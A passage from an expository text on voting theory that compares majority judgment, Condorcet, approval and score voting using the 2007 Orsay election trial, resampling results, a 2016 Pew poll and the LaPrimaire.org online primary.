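| Royal | 42.4% | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Bayrou | 40.8% | 27.8% | 31.4% |

Royal and Bayrou both have a median of Good. Royal was graded above Good by 42.4% of voters, the largest of the four shares above or below the median, and that put her ahead by about nine voters. Balinski and Laraki explain that many supporters of Royal and Sarkozy had Bayrou as their second choice, which helps him in one-to-one contests however low their grades for him are. In the three precincts together, about two-thirds of voters had Good or lower as their second-highest grade. This explains why majorities and medians can favor different candidates, but it isn't a strong reason to prefer Royal in this precinct, where Bayrou got Good or better from more voters than she did.

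Orsay liked Bayrou more than France did. To correct for this, Balinski and Laraki picked 501 of the ballots so that the first choices roughly matched the national result. From these they drew 10,000 random samples of 201 ballots and recorded the winners:

| Count | Royal | Bayrou | Sarkozy | Tie or cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | 142 | 8,329 | 974 | 555 |
| Highest average | 139 | 9,463 | 239 | 159 |
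| Majority judgment | 606 | 4,326 | 5,065 | 3 |
| Approval, Good or better | 23 | 9,465 | 40 | 472 |
| Approval, Very Good or better | 467 | 658 | 7,947 | 928 |

These totals set a minimum for how often each method rejected the Condorcet winner. Bayrou was the Condorcet winner in 8,329 samples, but majority judgment elected him in only 4,326 and tied in three, so it rejected him at least 4,000 times, or in at least 40% of all samples. Approval voting with the bar at Very Good rejected him at least 6,743 times. Score voting instead rejected Sarkozy, who was the Condorcet winner in 974 samples. It elected him in 239 and tied in 159, so it rejected him at least 576 times, or in at least about 6% of all samples.

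Balinski and Laraki count the 40% result in favour of majority judgment. They think a method that always elects the centrist pulls every candidate to the centre, while one that never does splits society into two blocs. A supporter of the Condorcet winner criterion would count the same result against majority judgment. But the 10,000 samples all come from the same 501 ballots and so represent a single close election. They don't show that majority judgment would reject the Condorcet winner in 40% of different elections.

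A separate trial by Baujard and Igersheim fits the high figures for Bayrou. In six precincts elsewhere in France, 2,836 people cast approval ballots on the same day. Bayrou came first with 49.7%, ahead of Sarkozy with 45.2% and Royal with 43.7%, although Sarkozy easily led the official vote in those precincts.

All these Condorcet winners depend on inferring rankings from grades, and the Orsay trial allows a check on that inference. The grades implied that Royal would beat Sarkozy in the three precincts by 52.3% to 47.7%. Two weeks later she got 51.3% there in the real second round. In a similar test, approval ballots predicted the result much less accurately. After a trial in 2002, estimates of Jacques Chirac's share against Le Pen ran from 61% to 80%, depending on how one counted voters who had approved of both or neither, but he actually got 89.3%.

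### Polls and an online primary

Whether Hollande was the Condorcet winner in the 2012 French poll depends mainly on his contest with Bayrou, and their grade distributions are consistent with either candidate winning it. If voters approve of every candidate they graded Good or better, Bayrou leads Hollande by 59.3% to 56.7%. If they approve only of those they graded Very Good or better, Hollande leads by 45.1% to 34.1%. The poll is weaker evidence than a vote because it did not decide an election.

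The same uncertainty affects Pew's American poll of March 2016, which covered the five candidates still seeking a nomination, including John Kasich and Bernie Sanders, who both lost. Kasich had the highest median and the highest average, even if we count the 9% who had never heard of him as grading him Terrible. If a grade of Average or better counts as approval, he leads with 72%, against 62% for Sanders. If only Good or better counts, Sanders leads with 36%, against 33% for Kasich.

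LaPrimaire.org was an online primary in which French citizens used majority judgment to choose an independent candidate for the 2017 presidential election. The 32,685 people who graded the five finalists had chosen to take part and were not a cross-section of France. Each finalist's grades dominated those of the finalists ranked lower, so score voting would have produced the same order with any points that rise with the grade. The winner's median was Excellent, the top grade, so at least half the voters graded nobody above the winner, and no more than half can have preferred any given rival. A rival could still have won a one-to-one count against the winner, but only if many voters had given both of them Excellent.
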